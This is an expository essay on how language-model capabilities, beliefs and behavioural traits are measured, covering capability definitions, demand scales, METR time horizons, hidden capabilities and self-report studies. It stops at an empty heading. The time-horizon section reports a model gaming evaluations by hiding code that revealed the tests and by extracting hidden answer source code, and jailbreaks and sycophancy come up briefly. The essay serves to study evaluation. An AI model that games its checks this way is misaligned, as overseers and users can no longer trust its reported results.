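Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the conditional analysis to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Most of the paper is about how to test such a claim.

To test the claim that a model can add two-digit numbers, an evaluator first needs a set of queries and a success condition. Each query is one of the 8,100 possible pairs of numbers, such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum, in this case 57. A success condition can also apply to the model's internal states, for example by requiring that they represent both numbers.

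The queries may be a poor test of the ability, which means the test lacks construct validity. For example, a model might add each column of digits separately, without carrying from the units to the tens. It would correctly give 57 for 23 + 34, but 85 for 36 + 59, where the answer is 95. It would be right on the 55 per cent of pairs whose last digits add up to nine or less, so it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of such pairs. Harding and Sharadin recommend checking whether a test agrees with other tests of the same ability, differs from tests of other abilities and resembles the situations where people will use the model.

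The evaluator also has to turn the query (23, 34) into a prompt such as "What is 23 + 34?", perhaps with some worked examples first. The prompt format is one of the background conditions, the features of the test that can affect performance without belonging to the model. Harding and Sharadin compare them to the lighting when an expert has to distinguish Ming vases from forgeries, since an expert who fails in a dark room hasn't lost the ability.

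Defining an ability as reliable success under at least one set of background conditions is too generous, although Harding and Sharadin think that most practitioners implicitly use this definition. An evaluator could put the right answer into every prompt, as in "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" Any model that can copy a number would then count as able to add.

### "Trying" without a mind

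Harding and Sharadin exclude these cases by counting only outputs that are attempts at the task. On their definition, a model can add if, under some background conditions, its output is reliably the correct sum whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at adding. They call such an output "trying" for convenience, and don't assume that the model has intentions or is an agent.

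The explanation should predict how the output would change in other circumstances. Their behavioural test checks that the output changes when the query changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. The table shows the expected results for three prompts that could each produce 57.

| Original prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 58 | 57 | Yes |
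| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | No |
| Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34? | Varies | Varies | No |

The evaluator runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, uses a test chosen in advance to discard outputs where the model didn't try the task, and calculates the success rate on the rest. Suppose a model is given 1,000 sums under one prompt format. It changes the subject in 300 cases, tries to add in 700 and gets 693 of those right. Its accuracy is 69.3 per cent over all the queries but 99 per cent when it tries, so it can add.

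"Reliably" has no fixed threshold. Evidence of an ability is stronger when the success rate is higher and when the model makes more attempts. A model that tried only ten of the 1,000 sums would give us much less reason for confidence, even if it got all ten right. Harding and Sharadin also let the threshold depend on the ability, because even one success may be worrying if the task is to produce hate speech.

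The test has limits, several of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. It can't distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. In translation, almost any change to the wording also changes the query, so there may be no irrelevant changes to try. Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators may sometimes have to look inside the model to find out what it is doing.

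It is also unclear whether the model that never carries is trying to add. Its answer changes from 85 to 86 when 36 + 59 becomes 37 + 59, and stays the same when the question is reworded. It therefore passes the behavioural test, so it is apparently trying to add and failing. But "adding without carrying" predicts its answers better than "adding" does, so by the definition it may not be trying to add. Harding and Sharadin want to allow for models that try and fail, but if every systematic error counted as success at some other task, only unsystematic errors could count against an ability.

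Harding and Sharadin's account also depends on where people will use the model, since they consider only changes that could occur there. A network that only counts brackets would pass every test on familiar strings. They would say that it has a "deployment-specific" ability, meaning one it has in a particular setting, but not the general ability. We can't use the deployment-specific claim to predict how the network would handle `())(`.

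### Where does the model end?

To decide what a model can do, we also need to decide what belongs to the model. Harding and Sharadin take the model to be its core function, the calculation from tokens to logits that its architecture and weights determine. They treat the tokenizer, the sampling method, hidden instructions, filters and tools as background conditions.

They regard the choice as largely a matter of convention. Their guiding principle is that anything evaluators hold fixed in every test can count as part of the model. In practice, evaluators often vary everything except the core function. They cite experiments in which changing the tokenizer, which splits the input into tokens, significantly improved language models' performance on a set of abstract puzzles. These experiments revealed an ability the models already had if the tokenizer is a background condition, but compared two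 different models if it is part of the model.

The sampling method can make a similar difference. Before applying softmax, the program usually divides the logits by a number called the temperature. Suppose that a model has only two possible answers to a sum, and that the correct one's logit is higher by 3. At temperature T, the model gives the correct answer with probability

1/(1 + e^(−3/T))

With the same weights, the model gets such sums right 95 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 3. If we treat temperature as a background condition, the model can do such sums, because we can lower the temperature until it is almost always right. If a company fixes the temperature at 3 and we treat that setting as part of the model, the model gets more than a quarter of them wrong.

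A system with a calculator attached may multiply 12-digit numbers perfectly even if its core function can't. "The model can multiply" would then be true of the product but false of the model in Harding and Sharadin's sense. They accept that sufficiently complex scaffolding, such as a program that chains many calls to a language model, can be a reason to speak of a new model.

Comparisons between models raise the same issue. A prompt format that suits one model may hinder another, so giving every model the same prompts can be unfair. Harding and Sharadin would compare models under the conditions where each does best, provided that it is trying to do the task. This is a sensible way to compare abilities, but it doesn't predict which model will do better when people all type the same question.

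### Filters and fine-tuning

Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks every phishing email its model writes. Harding and Sharadin describe the filter as a mask. The model can still write phishing emails, even though the system of model and filter can't. Someone who tested only the system would wrongly predict that the model would be harmless without the filter.

Fine-tuning can act more like a fink, though Harding and Sharadin don't make this comparison. Suppose a model fails at addition under every prompt, and an evaluator trains it on 500 sums to check for a hidden ability. If the model then succeeds, the training may have revealed an ability it already had, or it may have created the ability, as the electro-fink makes a dead wire live.

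Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a new one, but they take success after very little further training as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. It is hard to say in general how much training counts as very little, but a comparison with a model known to lack the ability would help. If that model learned addition equally well from the same 500 sums, the first model's success would not be evidence that it could add before the training.

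### From "can" to "tends to"

An ability depends on what happens when a model tries, whereas a tendency also depends on how often it tries. If we ignore accidental successes, we can write the relationship as:

P(success) = P(tries) × P(succeeds when it tries)

Suppose a chatbot tries to comply with 2 per cent of requests for phishing emails and succeeds in 90 per cent of those attempts. It then produces a working email for 1.8 per cent of requests. If a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its training, makes it try 80 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 72 per cent. The jailbreak has changed only the chatbot's tendency to try, since its attempts still succeed 90 per cent of the time.

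According to Harding and Sharadin, training on human preferences mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things. They note that such training changes the weights relatively little, that a small amount of further training can undo it, and that the right prompts can get around it. Showing a model worked examples in the prompt also affects whether it tries to do the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

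To predict a model's behaviour, we need to know more than its abilities. A model that can write phishing emails would reliably do so under some background conditions if it tried, but people may never use it under those conditions. We also need to know how often it tries when given the prompts people actually write, and whether that tendency stays the same across situations.

The hardest case for the analysis is a model whose training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" is definitely true or false here. They suggest that the analysis might be amended so that a model has an ability if some action available to it would typically have the right result when the model tried to perform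 it. A model that never set out to produce hate speech might still do so when it tried to write dialogue for a racist character. On this version, an action is available to the extent that the model assigns high probability to text that would carry it out.

### Does belief depend on what is inside?

People also predict what a model will write from what they think it believes. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, describes having a belief as being disposed to behave in an appropriate way in certain circumstances. On this view, a model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia would say so when asked, recommend Canberra to someone who wanted to visit the national parliament, and correct a user who said the capital was Sydney. Some versions of the view also include dispositions to have experiences, such as feeling surprised, which a language model may lack. But if the behavioural dispositions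 are enough for some form of belief, whether a model has that form of belief doesn't depend on its architecture.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) discuss a closely related view called interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour, whatever its internal states are like. They contrast this with representationalism, the view that a belief requires an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on the rest of the system. They don't settle on either view.

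They find strong evidence that language models represent the world. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Simple classifiers applied to its internal activity identified whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers altered this activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. Some later work suggests that the network predicts moves using thousands of narrow rules, so the representation may be less orderly than it first appeared.

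The dispositional view lets us predict a model's new answers from its past ones. For example, a model that has consistently treated Canberra as Australia's capital should do so in a new conversation about Australian politics. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious obstacle is instability, because a small change to a prompt can lead to a very different answer. If a model names Canberra in one conversation and Sydney in the next, it isn't clear that it has a belief about which city is the capital.

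They offer two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. This may save the idea that models have beliefs, but it makes those beliefs much less useful for prediction, since we would have to learn them again in every conversation. The other is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes writes things it doesn't believe. This could explain almost any answer after the fact, but we could test it the way Harding and Sharadin test for trying. If a model is trying to please the user, its answer should change when the user expresses a different opinion and stay the same when the user only rewords the question.

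A representational account would also let us predict how the model's answers would change if we altered the internal state, and it could help us detect a belief that the model doesn't express. But first we have to find the right state. Millière and Buckner describe four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for a belief-like state: it should track the truth, be logically consistent with the model's other states, be detectable by the same method across subjects, and guide what the model writes. Classifiers trained to recognise true statements have failed badly on consistency and on detection across subjects. They did worse than chance when researchers tested them on the negations of statements they had been trained on.

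Measuring how strongly a model believes something is difficult too. One method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. Millière and Buckner report Keeling and Street's objection that the count depends on the temperature. In the earlier example, the model would seem 95 per cent sure of a sum at one temperature and 73 per cent sure at another.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to have the easier task, since researchers can examine every part of a language model. (Only researchers with access to the weights can do this.) Goldstein and Levinstein add that instability is also a problem for representationalists, because a state that guides the model's answers under one prompt but not another may not be a belief.

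On a dispositional view, a model's internals can still matter as evidence of how it would answer prompts that nobody has tried. *Unfinkable dispositions* uses the term "causal basis" for the properties that would make a particular glass shatter when struck. An engineer who knew enough about those properties could predict that the glass would break if struck, without having to strike it. Someone who knew how a bracket network worked could likewise predict its answer to `())(`, even if its ability to check nesting depended only on the answers it would give.

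## Do measured capabilities predict success on new tasks?

Saying that a model can do arithmetic doesn't tell us how likely it is to get a particular sum right. For that, we need to measure the model's ability and the sum's difficulty on the same scale. The simplest way to combine the two is a logistic equation:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − demand)))

Here P is the chance of success, demand is the task's difficulty, and a sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get harder. If ability equals demand, P is 50 per cent. With a = 2 and an ability of 3.2, the model succeeds on about 92 per cent of tasks at demand 2 and 17 per cent at demand 4. With a = 0.5, the figures would be 65 and 40 per cent, so knowing a task's difficulty would help us much less to predict success.

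An average test score depends on both the model's ability and the test's difficulty. With a = 2, this model, whose ability is 3.2, would score about 54 per cent on a test split equally between tasks at demands 2 and 4, but only about 24 per cent if nine out of ten tasks were at demand 4.

Psychologists use equations like this in item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together, from a record of who answered what correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has applied the theory to language models to produce a single capability index. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival method, objects that the scale of such an index depends on which models and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) went into it, and these change every few months. A bigger problem for predicting behaviour is that most versions of the theory can't estimate the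 difficulty of a question nobody has answered yet.

### Rating questions in advance

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each question's difficulty from its text, using rubrics they wrote for 18 scales. (This is not the Zhou group that devised RASP-L.) Eleven scales cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+". As a rule of thumb, each step up means a tenth as many people could answer. A separate rating gives the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, which is 75 per cent with four options.

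GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. One question, about a 58-year-old man, got a 5 for knowledge of applied sciences such as medicine, a 2 for quantitative reasoning and a 0 for spatial reasoning. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good, but people who hadn't worked on the project might have agreed with GPT-4o less.

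Fifteen language models then answered all the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues took three steps:

1. They kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the one they wanted to measure.
2. They calculated the share of right answers at each level.
3. They fitted a falling logistic curve to these shares. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

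Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, so we should expect it to answer about half of the questions of that difficulty correctly, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones. It answered 62 per cent of the 3,785 questions for this scale correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would lower this average to below 40 per cent but leave the ability unchanged.

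The measurement is less reliable for the strongest models. The battery has few questions at level 5 or above, and the best models answer many of those correctly, so some of their curves cross 50 per cent only beyond the tested range. Where those curves cross depends partly on the fit's assumption that success falls to zero at level 20.

### Forecasts for unfamiliar benchmarks

We can sometimes predict a failure by comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. The outcome is harder to predict when several demands are close to the model's abilities.

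Zhou and colleagues therefore made their main predictions with random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. They trained one forest for each language model. Each forest uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. It is trained on the model's results on other questions and doesn't use the model's ability profile, so its success is better evidence for the rating scales than for the ability scores.

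They compared it with two classifiers that work from the question's wording: a random forest given the average of the words' numerical representations, and a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. The averages over the 15 models give more weight to the more accurate models.

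| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word averages | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, but training a forest on them took four seconds instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the word averages did slightly worse than guessing. Predicting from a model's average accuracy would score 0.5 throughout because it gives every question the same chance of success.

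The estimated probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates on unfamiliar benchmarks, differing by 3.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.1 for the fine-tuned model. This matters if someone wants to know how many errors to expect as well as which answers to check first.

These predictions require GPT-4o to rate the new question, but the model being predicted doesn't have to answer it. Counterfactual simulation and measures of circuit use require running that model on the question, so these predictions are forecasts in a stronger sense.

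The advantage was smaller for the six models in the study that reason at length before answering. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings averaged about 0.70 for these models, compared with 0.68 for the fine-tuned Llama. For OpenAI's o1, the ratings scored 0.710 and Llama 0.704, whereas for GPT-4o the scores were 0.826 and 0.740. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker forecasts to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones, and expect a broader set of questions to help. The ADeLe Team, which includes Zhou, acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version of the study.

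Some of the predictive power comes from the format of the questions. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rank the chance of guessing wrongly second among the ratings that contributed most to the forecasts. The researchers also chose tasks with objective answers, removed questions that GPT-4o judged to be wrongly labelled, subjective or ambiguous, and dropped those on which two automatic graders disagreed. This selection would have excluded many of the requests that people make of chatbots.

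### Time horizons

A simpler approach uses a single demand, the time that a person would need for the task. METR, a nonprofit research group, gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. It then estimates the task length at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of success, which it calls the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take, not how long the model works.

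This is the earlier equation with the logarithm of the human time as the demand. Suppose a model's horizon is two hours and a is 1 per doubling of the time. The model then succeeds on 73 per cent of one-hour tasks, 27 per cent of four-hour tasks and 12 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

The ADeLe Team compares the time horizon with its own scale for the length of a question, and argues that any single dimension has limited predictive power. The team is promoting an alternative, but its objection is reasonable. If fixing a bug and drafting a contract both take a person an hour, this equation gives the model the same chance of success at each, even if it is much better at programming than at law. METR's tasks are about software, so its measurements provide no direct evidence about drafting contracts.

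A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests used to check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

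| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs of the same model. To see how this can happen, suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves it properly three times, fails without cheating twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if we discard the attempts that involved cheating and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success.

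How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone who needs working software and would reject a cheat should count it as failure, while someone who wants to know how often the model will get past an automatic check should count it as success. Discarding the cheating is closest to Harding and Sharadin's proposal, which considers only outputs that are attempts at the task. But if a model cheats mostly on tasks it couldn't solve honestly, the remaining attempts would make it look too capable. Discarding also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

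METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The longest tasks take people about a day, so horizons of 71 or 270 hours are extrapolations well beyond them. METR's earlier estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was less ambiguous, at 2 hours 42 minutes with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

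### Capabilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, but a model that fails a task may still be capable of it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied when this happens during training. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. Each prompt was a set of numbers specifying a colour and a size. To produce a small blue circle, a model had to combine two properties it had never seen together.

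Early in training, a model asked for a small blue circle produced something closer to one of the familiar combinations. For example, it tended to draw a small red circle if the difference in size was more noticeable than the difference in colour. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on small blue circles after about 8,000 steps, and others never learned to produce them.

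Park and colleagues tried two other ways of getting the image from models saved during training. In one, they changed the model's internal activity by adding or subtracting the component for a property such as "blue". In the other, which they call overprompting, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for instance asking for (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) on a red-green-blue scale. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps onward.

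The same interventions didn't work earlier in training, which is evidence against the idea that they supply the missing ability, as an electro-fink would. The researchers also took the part of a fully trained model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier versions of the same model. These versions began to produce the right images at about the same stage of training as with the other two methods. This suggests that the later training mainly connected the prompt to something the model could already do.

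Overprompting gives clearer evidence of an ability in Harding and Sharadin's sense than editing the internal activity does, because it changes only the input. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the calculation it performs, and editing the internal activity changes that calculation. Success after editing could therefore show that a slightly different model has the ability.

The results were similar with photographs of celebrities' faces. The researchers withheld pictures of women wearing hats, and the model didn't learn to produce them from ordinary prompts within two million training steps, but it began to produce them at around 500,000 steps when the researchers changed its internal activity. In an experiment with simple shapes, the researchers removed the word "red" from half of the prompts for red triangles and then asked for blue triangles. Three of five runs still failed with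 ordinary prompts after 2,000 steps, while overprompting worked from about 1,000 steps.

How we should interpret a failure therefore depends on what we want to predict. After 7,000 steps, the circle model could make a small blue circle, even though ordinary prompts failed to produce one. Those failures were still a good basis for predicting what a user would get from another ordinary prompt at that stage. But we can't predict from the hidden ability whether more training will make ordinary prompts work, since in some runs they never did.

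Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities suddenly, but their evidence comes mostly from tiny models and artificial images. They mention a parallel in language models, which did poorly on a set of difficult tasks until other researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

Ability profiles can help identify such cases. If a model usually succeeds at level 4 but fails a question whose demands are all at level 1, the prompt may be the cause. Two of the oldest models that Zhou and colleagues tested, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, often repeated the question instead of answering it. Neither had been trained to follow instructions, and their success rates were low even on easy questions. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of what they could have done with a more suitable prompt.

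### The same question in another format

Even a model that follows instructions can do worse when a prompt's wording or layout changes, as Llama-3-8B did on the reworded indirect object task. Zhou and colleagues think recent models are less sensitive to prompts than older ones, but still list this sensitivity as a source of unpredictability. Their ratings can't account for it, because GPT-4o would typically give two very similar phrasings the same levels. The forest would then predict the same chance of success for both, even if the model answered only one correctly.

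The simple equation could represent a change of format as a small shift in ability. Suppose a = 2 and the model's ability is 3.2, and that one format raises this ability by 0.5 while another lowers it by 0.5. At demand 1, the chance of success is above 96 per cent in both formats. At demand 3.2, it is 73 per cent in the first and 27 per cent in the second. If formats worked like this, they would matter much more for tasks near the model's limit than for easy ones. Real formats may also affect some kinds of task and not others, which a single shift can't represent.

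To predict how often users will get right answers, we also need to know which formats they use. Suppose a model gets 90, 70 and 40 per cent of sums right in three formats. Harding and Sharadin would judge its ability by the 90 per cent score. But if 10 per cent of users choose the first format, 30 per cent the second and 60 per cent the third, users will get right answers 54 per cent of the time.

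Other settings have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues asked most of the models to reason step by step, with a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer, and ran o1 at "low" reasoning effort. The profiles describe the models under those conditions, and o1 might have shown higher abilities at a higher reasoning effort.

METR believes that the exact wording of the instructions, and of the prompts in the program that runs the model, can also influence how often the model cheats. METR normally counts cheating as failure, so wording that discouraged cheating could raise a model's time horizon even if the model became no better at programming.

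## Do behavioural traits hold from one situation to another?

People describe models by traits, such as honesty or caution, and expect a trait to show in many kinds of situation. Psychologists have long disputed whether human traits work this way. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that a person's score on a trait questionnaire is a poor guide to how that person will act on a particular occasion. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites the book for the finding that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20. If trait and behaviour jointly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that 56 per cent of people who are above average on the trait are also above average on the behaviour, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

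One reply, which Seymour Epstein developed in 1979, is that traits predict averages better than single actions. Suppose that people's behaviour in any one situation has a correlation of r with their behaviour in any other. The average over n situations then has this correlation with the average over n different ones:

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and n = 20, the result is 0.83. So we might predict quite well who will talk most over a month of meetings, but not who will speak up at a particular meeting. Mischel himself later proposed, with Yuichi Shoda, that what stays stable in a person is a pattern of responses to particular situations. For example, someone may be reliably quiet with strangers and talkative with friends, which an average across situations would hide.

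### Scoring a language model's traits

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's traits entirely by its behaviour. A measure is any function that turns a list of prompts and answers into a score, such as the percentage of truthful answers, and a trait is a particular score on that measure. A model has the trait consistently, on a given distribution of prompts, if its scores on different samples have a small mean squared deviation from that score. For example, samples that are 88, 90 and 92 per cent truthful have a mean squared deviation from 90 of about 2.7, while for samples that are 80, 90 and 100 per cent truthful it is about 67.

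One of their experiments measured whether models intend to be harmless or helpful. They count an outcome as intended if the model changes its answer once that outcome is guaranteed to happen anyway. GPT-4 wrote the 669 multiple-choice questions, such as what to tell a user who is struggling to save money. Each question has two good options (here, making a budget and cutting non-essential purchases), one neutral option and two bad ones. After the model chooses an option, the researchers ask again, adding, for example, that the user has already made a budget. The model gets a point if its first choice was good and it switches to the other good option or the neutral one.

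The table shows scores for harmless intent, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained.

| Model | No examples | Two examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 19% | 87% | 91% |
| Llama 2 70B, before chat training | 41% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 29% | 33% | 12% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 19 per cent, did not necessarily choose harmful options the rest of the time, because picking the same harmless option twice also earned no point. The worked examples showed both stages of the task with suitable answers, so they may have taught the model what the task required without making it any more harmless. Whatever the reason, measuring the trait with one prompt format would have given a very bad forecast of the score with the other.

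The formal measure of consistency would not have detected the difference between the formats. In this experiment, Ward and colleagues collected one fixed answer to each question and then repeatedly drew 100 questions at random, so the scores varied only with which questions they drew. That spread depends mainly on the average score, with a standard deviation of roughly 3.9 percentage points for a score of 19 per cent and 3.4 for a score of 87 per cent. By this measure, GPT-3.5-turbo is about equally consistent in both formats, although the level of the trait differs greatly between them.

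Ward and colleagues also tested whether traits persist within a conversation. They call a trait "stationary" if earlier exchanges don't affect it and "reflective" if the model's later answers mirror its earlier ones. They filled the start of a conversation with answers that were harmful or untruthful to varying degrees. GPT-4's harmfulness stayed about the same whatever came before, while an older model, davinci, became more harmful after harmful answers. But after a long run of untruthful answers, only GPT-4 became less truthful. Ward and colleagues suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to learn from so many examples. A more capable model can therefore be less stable in some respects, and the same model can have both stationary and reflective traits.

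### What models report about themselves

If a model's answers to a questionnaire predicted its behaviour, learning its traits would take much less work than running thousands of behavioural tests. In *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave 12 chat models a questionnaire about self-regulation and a standard personality questionnaire, which measures the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. To measure sycophancy, for instance, the researchers asked a model about a moral dilemma, stated an opposing opinion, then asked again and checked whether the model changed its answer.

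About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Only 52 per cent of these went in the direction that studies of people would suggest, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The self-reports may have carried some information, since chance usually makes only about 5 per cent of links significant. But nobody could have used human psychology to predict whether a high score meant more or less of a behaviour. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B was an exception, with 82 per cent of its links in the expected direction.

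Han and colleagues also instructed models to adopt an agreeable persona, and then tested how well a model's scores revealed that it had received this instruction. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds by e^3.95, or about 52. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by e^0.03, or 1.03. The persona had changed the models' descriptions of themselves but had hardly affected the behaviour it should have influenced. (With other ways of writing the persona, the exponent for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32.)

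Personality questionnaires were written for people and may not capture how language models differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five stable dimensions, including verbosity and "guardedness", which covers caution and refusals. Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

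Across the 25 models, the average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09. Raters could see differences between the models, since their ratings of guardedness correlated at 0.63 with those of a panel of language models, but those ratings correlated at only −0.14 with the models' own reports. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, though with so few models the true value could be close to zero.

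On one dimension, responsiveness, the panel of language models agreed with self-reports more than people did, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.18. Researchers using only automated judges might have concluded that the questionnaire worked. But the difference between the correlations was barely significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

Contreras wrote the prompts to suit each dimension as a whole, not individual questionnaire statements. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) instead turned each questionnaire statement into a set of scenarios in which a user asks for advice and one of two actions fits the statement. In one scenario, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. To compare self-reports with advice, the researchers used only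 scenarios where fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed on an action, since a model might reasonably depart from its general tendency when one answer is clearly right. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of these scenarios.

Even when people were evenly divided about a scenario, though, a model typically gave the same recommendation in over 90 per cent of repeated runs. Single answers from ten models of different families also agreed at least 83 per cent of the time on average. To predict a model's advice about a particular dilemma, it would probably be better to ask a different model about the dilemma than to ask the first model about its personality.

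### When the questionnaire becomes part of the situation

Kocielnik and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that the Big Five traits were too broad. They switched to a method from the theory of planned behaviour, which asks about a specific action in a specific setting. They asked a model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game it was about to play, rather than whether it was cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

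They ran 11 models under 54 combinations of settings, such as temperature and system prompt. For each model, they calculated whether the settings that produced a stronger self-report also produced more of the behaviour, whereas Contreras compared different models with each other. They did this with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, and again with them in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how strongly a model's behaviour in one version correlated with its behaviour in the other.

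| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Specific questions clearly worked better than broad ones. In the same conversation, the best Big Five traits had correlations of at most 0.07 with the first three behaviours, while the specific questions averaged 0.40. That average leaves out implicit bias, where models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues say their theory predicts this reversal, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Including this negative correlation lowers the average to 0.25.

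The sycophancy results show why testing self-reports and behaviour in the same conversation can mislead. Models gave fairly similar self-reports in both versions of the test (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Answering questions about sycophancy had apparently changed how sycophantic they were, much as Martin's electro-fink changes the wire it is attached to. In actual use, a model rarely fills in a questionnaire just before it talks to someone, so the version with separate conversations is the relevant one for forecasts. In that version, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

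Giving the models detailed personas didn't restore the link for any of the other nine. It did make their self-reports more stable in three-quarters of the model-task combinations, so a company that customised a chatbot this way could easily get a consistent self-description that didn't predict the chatbot's behaviour.

### Narrow training with broad effects

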